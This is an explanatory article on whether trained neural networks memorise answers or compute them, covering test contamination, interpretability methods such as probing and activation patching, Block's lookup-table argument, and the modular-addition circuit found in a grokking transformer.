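# Learned algorithms and lookup tables in trained neural networks

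## How a trained network answers an input, and how researchers look inside it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program sets the weights by feeding the network examples, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks trained this way. Their developers choose the examples, the measure of error and the overall layout, but not the steps the trained network uses to get from an input to an answer. Those steps are hard to work out from the weights.

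Suppose someone types "37 + 48 =" into a language model and the model returns 85. The training text may have contained this exact sum, and the model may have stored the answer in its weights and looked it up as if in a table. Or training may have produced a procedure that adds the units, carries the one and adds the tens, which would work just as well on a sum nobody has ever written down. Either method would produce 85. Much of the disagreement about what language models can do is about which of these explanations holds, and for which tasks.

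### From examples to weights

Language models train on text that software has cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network learns to predict each token from the ones before it. After "The best pet is a", a good prediction gives high probability to "dog" and "cat" and almost none to "seventeen". To write a longer passage, the model adds its chosen token to the input and predicts again.

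Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a network trained to predict the next token need not work by keeping an enormous tally of which words tend to follow which. The training goal determines what counts as a good output, but not how the network produces it. A network whose training text contains many sums could lower its error by storing them or by learning to add. They interpret the evidence as showing that crude and sophisticated mechanisms work side by side in the same model.

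A network's size also does not show whether it has merely memorised its training data, since a network with room to store all of it may still learn something more general. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes an experiment from about ten years ago in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that successful image classifiers could learn a large set of pictures with random labels, which is possible only by memorising them. With the true labels, the same sort of network did well on new pictures, which classical learning theory gave no reason to expect from a model with enough capacity to memorise anything. Memorising can even help, because a network that stores the penguin as an exception does not have to distort what it has learned about other birds.

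### What a right answer on a new input rules out

The standard check for memorization is to test the network on examples kept out of training. If "37 + 48" never occurred in training, the network can't have stored its answer, so a correct answer rules out exact recall but doesn't show which other method the network used. It might have stored 37 + 47 = 84 and added one, or combined a rough estimate in the eighties with the stored fact that numbers ending in 7 and 8 have a sum ending in 5. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, makes the general point that two models with identical inputs and outputs may run radically different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut.

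A few wrong answers do not conclusively show that a model lacks the procedure either. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that linguists routinely attribute people's mistakes to limits of memory or attention and still credit them with the underlying ability. But anyone who explains a model's errors this way needs some independent evidence for the explanation.

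All this assumes that the testers know what the training data contained, as they do for a small network in a laboratory. But large language models train on text from all over the web, where people copy and discuss test questions along with their solutions. The leak of test material into training data is called contamination. Millière and Buckner cite evidence from 2023 that the training data of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, included solutions from the programming contest Codeforces. The model did much worse on problems that were not in its training data than its reported results suggested.

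In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on web text into which they had deliberately mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had 34 to 344 million weights, which is small by current standards. With up to ten copies, scores stayed near those of a model trained without the test, and at around a hundred they jumped to the maximum. But in almost every model, a single copy lowered the prediction error on the test text below the level that the researchers estimated for clean training with unlimited computing power. Test material can therefore have a measurable effect on the weights even when there is too little of it to raise the scores much.

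The researchers then reworded the questions while keeping the numbers, or changed the numbers while keeping the wording. In both cases, scores dropped to 0.04 percent or less, the same range as the clean models, however many copies the model had seen. Models normally choose each token partly at random. When the researchers raised this randomness from none to a common setting, clean and lightly contaminated models lost about half their score, while heavily contaminated ones did up to 40 times worse. A model must reproduce a memorised solution token by token, and one wrong token can make the rest go wrong.

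This is how a network behaves when it relies almost entirely on storage. It is weak evidence of how storage and skill mix in a large commercial model, because networks this small had no ability in competition mathematics to fall back on. Large models may also depend less on exact wording. *FictionalQA* (2025), which presents a dataset of invented facts for studying memorisation, cites earlier work in which reworded copies of test questions in the training data also raised scores.

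Developers who have the training text can search it for overlap with test questions. In *HRM-Text* (2026), a report on a new language model, the developers looked for runs of tokens that appeared in both, grouped the questions by how much they overlapped, and tested whether the model's scores differed between groups by more than chance would explain. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, the scores did differ when the search used runs of 13 tokens, but not when it used runs of 20. The result depends on the run length, which has no obviously right value, and a search for matching strings misses paraphrases. Outsiders cannot run this search if the developer keeps the training data private. They can write new questions, or keep a test secret and update it, but a model that passes has only shown that it did not recall those exact items.

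### The parts of a transformer

Tests from the outside leave many questions unanswered, so some researchers examine the network's internal workings directly. This field, called mechanistic interpretability, mainly studies the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

A transformer turns each token of the input into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At each layer two kinds of component read the vectors and add something to them. With $h_{\ell}$ for the vectors after layer $\ell$, Barez and colleagues write the step, with some technical detail left out, as

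$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \text{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}).$$

Because every component only adds its output to a running total, researchers can ask what any one of them contributed.

The term Attn stands for a group of attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Each head computes three smaller vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the current position. In "37 + 48 =", the position of the equals sign starts with no information about 37 or 48, so attention heads have to move that information there.

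The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer then processes each position separately. It consists of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers at that position and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it, such as replacing negative values with zero. MLP layers transform information, and they also seem to store much factual knowledge. Knowing that an MLP layer produced an answer is therefore not enough to tell whether the layer computed the answer or retrieved it from storage.

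After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token it could produce next. Without random sampling, it outputs the token with the highest logit.

Many models also write out intermediate steps before the final answer, which is called chain of thought. Each written step becomes part of the input for the next, so a procedure can run partly in the text and partly in the network. Researchers can test whether the written steps affect the answer by changing them. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), researchers changed a single value in a model's written-out multiplication, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue to see whether the answer changed.

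### Reading, removing and replacing internal states

Researchers can record every number inside an artificial network and overwrite any of them while it runs. One method, called probing, only requires recording them. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes it as training a classifier to predict some property from a model's internal representations. To test whether a model keeps track of the carry in 37 + 48, for example, researchers run it on many sums, record the vector at some layer each time, and train a small separate classifier to predict from those vectors whether a sum has a carry. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) uses such probes for the result digit, the incoming carry and the raw column total. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes on the best layers recovered the correct result of a step in a chain of thought 80 to 90 percent of the time.

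A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with the word. The probe may also do the arithmetic itself. If the vector contains the digits 7 and 8 but no carry, a large enough classifier can learn to add them and find the carry. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) lists this problem among the reasons for keeping probes small. Barez and colleagues describe a common safeguard, which is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy on those labels from its accuracy on the real property. A small difference means that the probe's success is poor evidence about the model.

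To find out whether a model depends on what a probe reads, researchers have to intervene in the model's computation. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) did this while the model was adding, by pushing its internal vector along the direction that a probe associated with an incoming carry. The paper compared the effect with that of equally large pushes in three random directions, on 73 problems where flipping the carry should change exactly one digit of the result. A larger effect than that of the random pushes would mean that the carry signal helps determine the digit. No effect would be less conclusive, because the test would miss a carry that the model spreads over several tokens or layers.

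Ablation is a cruder method, in which researchers switch a part off, by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, and see what goes wrong. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) used ablation to study arithmetic in Meta's LLaMA 3.2-3B. The researchers gave the model 4,401 expressions and converted the vectors at every layer into logits, as if each layer were the last. In 2,799 cases the intermediate result became the top-scoring token somewhere between layers 16 and 27, always directly after an MLP layer. When they ablated attention, especially in layers 5, 11 and 19, the intermediate result appeared much less often. The MLP layers thus seem to produce the intermediate result and to depend on information from attention. The model appears to work in stages, as one would expect of a procedure, though each stage could still be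 a lookup.

If ablating a part of a network hurts its performance on a task, the part is needed for that task, but it may be needed for many others too. Disabling a part that helps the model parse English, for example, may also stop it from answering sums. Individual neurons, too, often respond to several unrelated things. An ablation that has no effect doesn't prove that the part does nothing, because another part may compensate. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which certain heads cause the model to complete with "Mary". When researchers ablate one of these heads, a backup head that is normally not involved in the task takes over. In another study they cite, such backup made up for about 70 percent of the loss, so the original part looked much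 less important than it was.

Activation patching replaces an internal state with the corresponding state from another run. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal states. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replace the state of one component with the saved one, and compare the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". If the patch moves the answer towards Paris, that component carries information about which landmark the sentence is about, and the model uses it. Everything the two prompts share, such as the English language and the request for a place, stays fixed, which makes patching far more precise than ablation.

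Copying a component's output from one run to another can give different results depending on the direction of the copy. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", and one attention head carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words into the answer. If researchers replace the head's output in this run with its output from a run on random words, the model no longer produces "Prize", so the head is necessary. If they instead insert the head's output from the "Nobel Peace" run into the run on random words, the model still does not produce "Prize", because "Peace" is missing. The head is not sufficient on its own, so an experimenter who tried only the second direction would overlook it.

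For arithmetic, the natural pair of prompts is two sums that differ only in their numbers. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) uses such pairs, as well as pairs that differ only in the operator. But a patch moves everything that differs between the runs, which can mislead researchers. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, researchers patched a Llama model and at first seemed to have located the carry at the last token in the middle layers. They concluded that they had more likely found the tens digit of the answer. Going from 37 + 48 = 85 to 37 + 41 = 78, for example, removes the carry and lowers the tens digit from 8 to 7. The two always changed together in their prompts, so patching could not distinguish them.

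*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) shows that results for the same model can also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt and score the output. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a result holds only for the kind of prompt tested. Researchers often combine many patches to isolate a circuit, the subset of parts that carries out one task. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain.

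## What separates a lookup table from an algorithm

A lookup table stores an answer for each input, so answering means finding the right entry. An algorithm, or procedure, works out the answer from the input in a sequence of steps that is the same for many inputs. Both compute a function, which in mathematics is just a pairing of inputs with outputs, so very different methods can compute the same function.

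A lookup table for adding any two whole numbers from 0 to 999 needs 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 entries, one of which pairs 457 + 268 with 725. Column addition needs a table of only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries, one for each combination of two digits and a carry or no carry from the column to the right. Each entry gives a digit to write down and either a carry or no carry. For 457 + 268, the units column has 7, 8 and no carry, which gives 5 and a carry. The tens column has 5, 6 and a carry, which gives 2 and a carry. The hundreds column has 4, 2 and a carry, which gives 7. The two methods agree on all million inputs, so nobody could tell from the answers alone which one was used.

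A full lookup table for addition grows quickly as the numbers get longer. For numbers of up to $n$ digits it needs $10^{2n}$ entries, so four-digit sums take 100 million. Column addition takes one more step for each extra digit but uses the same 200 entries throughout, one for each pair of digits with or without an incoming carry.

The algorithm thus contains a small table, and using the large table takes a small procedure, such as going to row 457 and then to column 268. Most systems combine storage with steps, so a useful measure is how many inputs use each stored item. An entry in the large table is used in one sum. The digit-table entry for 7, 8 and no carry is used in 20,505 of the million sums: 10,000 use it in the units column, 5,500 in the tens and 5,050 in the hundreds, and 45 of these use it twice. One intermediate design stores only the sums in which the first number is at least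 as large as the second, which takes 500,500 entries, and adds a rule for swapping the numbers when necessary. This is still mostly a table, but the rule makes nearly every entry work for two sums.

Any network with a finite set of inputs can be described as a table. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind point out that a neuron which outputs 3 for the basketball player LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge is in effect a small table of athletes, and that the network adds such tables together. The table description is exact even for a network that has learned a general rule, but such a network may also have a more useful description. For example, if a neuron in an image classifier has high values for exactly those pictures with a vertical edge on the left, "detects a left vertical edge" describes all of its entries, including those for pictures it has never received.

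The researchers reached this point after failing to explain how Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, recalls which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. They had narrowed the task down to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons, but found no meaningful intermediate steps, and now think there may be none. In what they call pure memorisation, past examples don't help with a new one, except by showing how common each answer is. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers does not help anyone work out Donovan Mitchell's team. Looking up the answer is then the only available method, so using it is not a defect in the model. They call other tasks memorisation with rules of thumb. Adding "s" gives the plural of most English nouns, but the plural of "child" has to be memorised.

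### A machine that stores every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block made the best-known argument that a lookup table differs from an intelligent system even when the two behave alike. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. That view grew out of the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

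Block considers every string of sentences that people could type one after another in an hour. The number of strings is enormous but finite. He imagines a very large team picking out the strings that read as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, and recording them on tape for a machine to search. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds all the strings that begin with A, chooses one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. If the team has chosen the strings well, the machine can reply sensibly in any conversation of up to an hour, but according to Block it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

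Ned Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a position he called psychologism. This position allows intelligent beings to process information differently from people. If Martians wrote good books and made good films, Block thought it would be chauvinism to deny them intelligence because their psychology differed from ours. His argument excludes only certain ways of producing the behaviour, such as searching a list of finished conversations.

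One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might take 100 such sentences, which gives $(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was refuting a claim about the concept of intelligence. He also suggested saving space by restricting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, storing one branching tree of replies instead of separate strings, or combining a few trees with tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. But he granted that such savings only postpone the point at which the table becomes too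 large.

The reply protects Block's conclusion about the concept of intelligence, but it doesn't make his machine a plausible account of any real network. A real network has far too few weights to store $10^{1500}$ conversations, so if it replies sensibly across an open-ended range of them, it can't just be looking up whole conversations. It could still be joining smaller stored pieces together. The argument from size also doesn't apply when the set of inputs is small, since a model with billions of weights could easily store a million sums.

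The philosopher Daniel Dennett favoured adding a condition to the definition, that an intelligent system can reply sensibly without an exponential growth of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid such growth. Block answered that accepting this condition means accepting his point, since it concerns what happens inside the system. He also thought the condition was hard to state. If an intelligent system must avoid exponential growth altogether, people may not qualify, because human thinking may only postpone it, but if postponing it is enough, some version of his machine may qualify.

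Block wrote that all the intelligence the string machine exhibits belongs to the programmers who compiled its strings. Another objection is that the same could be said of any machine people design. Block answered that programmers might give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, and what it did with them would then be its own. But if the string machine makes a clever pun, someone on the team thought of that pun. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

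In a footnote, however, Block says that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it without any programmers, because its processing is so elementary. This version of the argument is more useful for neural networks, since no one writes their entries by hand. Training can produce either a table or a procedure, and which one a network has learned depends on how it processes its inputs.

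### A hundred sentences or twenty words

Block's machine shows that two systems can behave alike while working differently, but it does not show how an observer could tell which is which. Philosophers of language faced this problem when they asked what ordinary speakers know about the meanings of their words. Linguists can write down a formal theory from which the meaning of every sentence follows, but most speakers would not recognise the theory as something they know. If they know it, they know it tacitly, without being able to state it.

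In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), Gareth Evans used a language whose ten names and ten predicates combine into 100 sentences, such as "John is bald" and "Harry is happy". *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a blog post on the debate that followed, sets out the rival theories. One theory lists the meaning of each sentence separately. Another gives the meanings of the names and predicates, with a rule for combining them. Both theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, so they fit equally well with what a speaker understands.

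Evans proposed that knowing such a theory tacitly means having one disposition for each expression that has its own entry in the theory. One speaker might understand the language through 100 dispositions and another through 20. As Wright (1986) explains the view, a satisfactory theory must then reflect the causal structure of the physical states, presumably in the brain, that make up these dispositions. This claim about the speaker's internal states has observable consequences.

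Suppose a teacher explains the ten sentences about John and the nine other sentences with "is bald". The learners have now met every word in the language but heard only 19 of its 100 sentences. A learner who acquires a disposition for each word can understand the other 81 immediately, while one who stores whole sentences still has to learn them. If an injury destroys the grasp of "bald", a speaker with a disposition for each word should lose all ten sentences that contain it, whereas a speaker with 100 separate dispositions could lose "John is bald" and keep "Harry is bald".

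Evans did not think this made the speaker's state a belief. A rat that has learned to avoid a poisonous food can use what it learned only to avoid that food. A person who believes the food is poisonous can also warn the family, plan a murder, or take small doses to build up resistance. Evans held that tacit knowledge of language is more like the rat's state, since it serves only speaking and understanding. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* goes further and denies that it is any form of knowledge. Whether the state is a belief or knowledge matters less than it may seem for telling a lookup table from an algorithm, because a pocket calculator has a procedure for adding but no beliefs.

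In 1987 Martin Davies described a counterexample to the test from loss. In his example, a speaker stores the meanings of all 100 sentences separately, in a grid of memory cells with a row for each name and a column for each predicate. The cells depend on nutrients that reach them along the rows and columns. If the supply to the "bald" column fails, the speaker loses all ten sentences with that word, just as if a single entry for it had been lost, even though there is no such entry. The pattern of loss comes from the supply lines, which work the same way whatever the cells store.

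Davies therefore also looked at how speakers revise what they know. When a speaker with a single entry for "bald" learns that the word now means "tall", changing that entry changes how they understand all ten sentences containing it. In the grid, a new meaning for "John is bald" would leave the other nine "bald" cells unchanged. Davies also used revision to separate speakers who have one general rule for combining names with predicates from speakers whose rule is built into each of the ten predicates. According to the blog post, this probably doesn't close the gap, because someone might construct a case in which changes spread through the grid by a mechanism that is no more sensitive to the contents than the nutrients are. That seems possible, but each such mechanism has to imitate more of what a shared entry would do, and at some point it may be simpler to say that the system has one.

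Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies a later version of Davies's account to language models. This version mainly requires a causal common factor, a single component through which the system handles all inputs of a certain kind. In her example, a small network completes sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and sentences about the Brandenburg Gate with "Berlin". If the network has memorised each sentence, changing one internal connection alters one answer, whereas if all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower pass through one component, changing that component alters the answers to all of them.

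Davies thought that neural networks could not meet his conditions. A network represents "coffee" somewhat differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so no identical internal pattern would lead both inputs to the same component. Budding answers that similar patterns may be enough, since modern language models represent words with related meanings by vectors that lie close together. Her main evidence is an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The change carried over to rewordings, and the model even described walking past the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. This is good evidence of a common factor for one fact, but not of an algorithm, because a table with a single entry for the tower's location, reachable from many wordings, would respond to the edit in the same way.

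### Three tests

Learning, loss and revision suggest three tests for both speakers and networks: how well the system does on held-out inputs, whether many of its answers depend on a shared cause, and whether its method transfers to a changed rule. A system that is neither a plain table nor a full algorithm can pass any of these tests, and a system with a real algorithm can fail them.

Testing a system on inputs held out of training does not always separate a lookup table from an algorithm. A plain table of the training examples will fail the test except by luck. But a system that stores most plurals and adds "s" to any noun it has no entry for will do well on new nouns, though it will get some irregular ones wrong, such as "childs" for "children". The test also concerns how the system acquired its answers more than how it produces them now. Someone could fill in a million-entry addition table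 by column addition, forget the method, and then look up sums whose answers nobody had ever shown them. The test can't be applied to Block's machine, because its programmers left no conversation out of its table.

A failure is also hard to interpret without knowing which inputs cause it. For example, a network might have learned column addition for only three columns. It would add any new three-digit numbers correctly but fail on four-digit ones, and a tester could mistake that failure for a lack of any procedure.

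One test for an algorithm is whether many answers share a cause. The tester damages or changes one part of the system and records which answers change. Deleting an entry from the million-entry table makes one sum wrong. Deleting the entry for 7, 8 and no carry from the digit table makes 20,505 sums wrong, and the tester can list them in advance. That prediction matters because breaking many answers at once is weak evidence of an algorithm. A transformer that stored all million sums in its MLP layers would be an ordinary counterpart to Davies's grid. It would still need attention heads to bring the two numbers together, so switching those heads off would spoil every answer even though the answers are stored in a table.

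Rewriting a part is therefore a better test than removing it. If the tester changes the digit-table entry for 7 and 8 to give 4 and a carry, then 37 + 48 should come out as 84, 457 + 268 should come out as 724, and sums that don't use the entry should not change. Damage to a part that the calculation merely depends on, such as a supply line, would not produce this pattern. Activation patching lets researchers make this kind of change in a neural network if they can find where the network holds the intermediate value.

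A network that computes its answers may fail the test because it has several copies of the same part. If it had learned a separate digit table for each column, changing the entry in the units table would affect only 10,000 sums. If it had a backup copy, like the attention heads that take over when researchers disable the usual ones, changing one copy might affect no sums. Such a result shows that the tester has not found a single common part, but the network could still be using the same steps for many inputs.

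**Transfer to a changed rule.** The tester changes one rule and leaves the rest of the method alone. In base 9, for example, a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. For 37 + 48, the units add up to fifteen, which is one nine and six left over, so the adder writes 6 and carries 1. The tens then add up to 8, and the answer is 86. Someone who understands column addition can work this out with a new digit table of 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 entries and the old rule for passing the carry to the left, whereas the million stored base-10 sums are mostly useless in base 9.

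A sum in which no column reaches nine looks the same in base 9 and base 10. This is true of 91,125 of the 531,441 possible sums of two numbers with up to three base-9 digits, or about 17 percent. A base-10 table would therefore get about 17 percent of randomly chosen base-9 problems right without adapting, so a careful tester leaves out the sums that look the same in both bases. A system could also pass a base-9 test because its training data included base-9 sums, in which case it may have two tables.

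A pocket calculator fails the transfer test. It has a reliable procedure for adding, but the user can't change its rule for carrying, so 37 + 48 always gives 85. Language models have often done worse on variants of this kind than on the familiar task. They may have stored answers to the familiar version, or they may have a procedure with the usual rule built in. The transfer test measures how flexibly a system can use what it has learned, as Evans's contrast between the rat and the person who knows about poison did. To find out whether a system has a fixed procedure, the tester also needs results from held-out inputs and interventions.

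### Asking the question task by task

Recent philosophy of language models has largely followed Block in looking at how the system produces its answers. Millière and Buckner warn against the Re-description Fallacy, which is to treat a general description of a model as an explanation of its behaviour. For example, a language model predicts the next token and multiplies matrices whether it stores its sums or calculates them. For causal explanation, they use a standard account on which X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. This account gives the shared-cause test a special standing because it is the only one of the three tests that acts directly on the mechanism. In an earlier companion paper, they argued that memorisation alone cannot account for everything these models do, though they acknowledge that this argument did not identify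 the mechanisms involved.

Beckmann and Queloz describe the sceptical view of language models as the claim that they are real-world approximations of Block's machine, or "Blockhead", perhaps more flexible than a fixed table but still dependent on shallow statistics. They instead propose three levels of understanding, each with its own kind of internal organisation. A model has conceptual understanding when it links many descriptions of a thing to one internal feature. It has understanding of the state of the world when it connects such features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. It has principled understanding when it stops relying on a set of memorised facts and instead uses a compact circuit that connects them, as one small network came to do while learning modular addition.

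Their scheme gives some credit to a stored fact if the model can reach it from many different wordings, so it does not divide tables exactly from algorithms. Only the principled level requires a procedure like column addition. They support the conceptual level with a feature that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet (2024). The feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model said it was the bridge. The feature's responses show that the model treats many descriptions of the bridge as belonging together, and the intervention shows that the feature can affect what the model writes. But no ordinary input would push the feature so high, so the intervention is weaker evidence of what the feature does in normal use.

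Because crude and sophisticated mechanisms coexist in one language model, Beckmann and Queloz recommend asking which of them carry out a particular task. They conclude that it is a mistake to ask where language models as a class belong between Block's machine and human understanding. The mechanisms for addition may differ from those for recalling an athlete's team, where there is nothing to compute.

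## Modular addition: a network that moved from storing answers to computing them

The best-understood case of a network that computes its answers is one trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. Five hours after ten o'clock, for example, is three o'clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and any sum of 113 or more is reduced by 113. So 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37, written as 100 + 50 ≡ 37 (mod 113).

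In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic and other tasks with exact rules. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) summarises their results. The network reached 100 percent accuracy on its training examples while still failing on held-out ones, and its accuracy on those rose steeply long afterwards. This delayed jump is called grokking. Grokking required a minimum amount of training data, which depended on the task. It happened sooner with regularisation, meaning changes to training that discourage complicated solutions. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, worked especially well.

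### A network with room for the whole table

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. The input was two numbers and an equals sign, and the output was a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. Each number was a single token without digits, so nothing in the input showed that 38 comes after 37.

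There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained the network on 30 percent of them, about 3,830, and held out the rest for testing. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. The network soon answered every training sum correctly but did badly on the held-out ones. After about 10,000 epochs, its held-out accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent.

The network could have fit its training data by storing the answers, without learning a rule. Each answer is one of 113 numbers and takes $\log_2 113 \approx 6.8$ bits to store, so the full table of $113^2$ sums takes about 87,000 bits. The network's layers had about 226,000 weights in total, enough to hold the table more than twice over even at one bit per weight.

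However, stored answers cannot explain the network's later accuracy. Even if the network could also swap the two numbers, its stored training sums would give the answers to only about 30 percent of the held-out sums, those whose reversed sum was in the training data. Copying the answer of the nearest training sum would not work either, because changing either number by one always changes the answer.

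### Adding numbers by adding angles

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers on circles and adds them as angles. On a circle with frequency $k$, consecutive numbers are $k/113$ of a full turn apart, so the number $a$ has the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network's embedding, which turns each token into a vector, represents this angle by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ for a few values of $k$.

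At frequency 14, each number n is 14 × n steps around a circle, where a step is 1/113 of a turn. The number 100 is at 1,400 steps, and removing the full turns leaves 44 steps, or about 140 degrees. The number 50 is at 22 steps, or about 70 degrees. Adding the two gives 66 steps, or about 210 degrees. The sum 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113, and 37 is also at 66 steps, since 14 × 37 = 518 and 518 − 4 × 113 = 66. Adding the angles gives the sum modulo 113 because a full turn leads back to the same point.

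The network has cosines and sines, not angles, so it needs the trigonometric identities for a sum. With $A = w_k a$ and $B = w_k b$ for the two angles, they are:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B$$

$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B$$

For 100 + 50 at frequency 14, the first identity gives (−0.768)(0.341) − (0.640)(0.940) ≈ −0.864, which is the cosine of about 210 degrees. The attention heads and the neurons together compute these products. An attention head can multiply because it outputs an attention weight times a value, and both can depend on the input numbers.

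The last step compares the result with the angle $C = w_k c$ of every candidate answer $c$ by means of a third identity:

$$\cos(A+B-C) = \cos(A+B)\cos C + \sin(A+B)\sin C$$

The output weights contain $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ for each candidate, so the network only has to multiply and add. The result is 1 when $c$ is the right answer and smaller otherwise. The network does this for five frequencies, which the researchers call key frequencies, and adds the results:

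$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\}} \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the differences between the scores would be tiny. On the circle for frequency 14, the neighbours of 37 are 29 and 45, because eight steps of 14 make 112, one short of a full turn. Frequency 14 alone therefore gives these wrong answers 0.9985 against 1 for the right one. The other frequencies arrange the numbers differently, so an answer that is close on one circle is usually far away on another. With equal weights for all five frequencies, the scores for 100 + 50 are:

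| Frequency | c = 37 (right) | c = 29 or 45 | c = 21 or 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.9985 | 0.9938 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.9904 | 0.9616 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.8187 | 0.3406 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.9861 | 0.9449 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.4177 | −0.6510 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers, 21 and 53, still score far below 5. In the trained network the frequencies have somewhat different weights, but the principle is the same.

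Like column addition, this method includes a small table, with one row of cosines and sines for each number. The row for 100 is used in 225 of the 12,769 sums, whereas each entry in a full table of answers is used in only one. After looking up the rows, the network does the same calculation for every sum. The trigonometry is centuries old, but nobody programmed the method into the network.

### How the researchers checked the method

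Nanda and colleagues first looked for repeating patterns. In every part of the network, internal values rose and fell regularly as one of the numbers being added increased. There would be little reason for this if the network had stored its sums one by one. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, showed that the embedding had substantial weight on only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies. The later parts of the network used five of these.

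The researchers then checked whether the weights perform the calculation. The weights from the neurons to the logits were almost exactly a combination of ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, with an error below 0.55 percent of their size. For each wave, these weights take a weighted sum of the neuron activations, and $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ explained 93 to 98 percent of the variance in these sums. The five-term score formula explained 95 percent of the variance in all of the about 1.4 million logits, one for each addition problem and candidate answer.

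For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variance in each neuron's output. Replacing the outputs of all 433 with their formulas had no effect on accuracy and raised the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, by only 3 percent. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the running network used the formulas in place of the neurons' outputs.

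As a last check, the researchers ablated the key frequencies and, separately, everything else. The intact network's loss on held-out sums was about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with 4.73 for guessing evenly among the 113 answers. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing all the other frequencies, about 95 percent of the total, lowered it by 70 percent. In a related test on the neurons, removing the ten directions that the output weights use raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing, while keeping only those directions halved the original loss. The key frequencies were therefore both necessary and sufficient, and the remaining parts slightly hurt performance.

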